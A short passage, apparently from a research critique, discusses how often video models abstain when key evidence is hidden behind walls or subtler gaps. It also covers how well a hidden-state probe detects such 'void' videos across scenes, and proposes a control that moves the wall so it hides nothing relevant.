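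How visible the gap is also matters. In the original evaluation, models abstained on 27.0% of the void videos in three scenarios with an obvious barrier, such as a tunnel, but on 4.9% in twelve scenarios with a subtler gap. The internal signal also varied by scene. A simple classifier based on average hidden states detected 89% of the void videos with a ball behind a wall, but only 18% of the shortened videos of balls falling through pegs and 7% of those with dice. Its threshold may have suited some scenes better than others, but a failure to express uncertainty would not by itself explain such large differences inside the model.

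A better test would keep the wall but move it so that it hides nothing needed to answer the question. A probe that still flagged the video would be detecting the wall rather than missing evidence. The researchers could also leave the wall in front of the collision and ask about something visible instead. The void and the control would then share a video, and both questions would be sensible.
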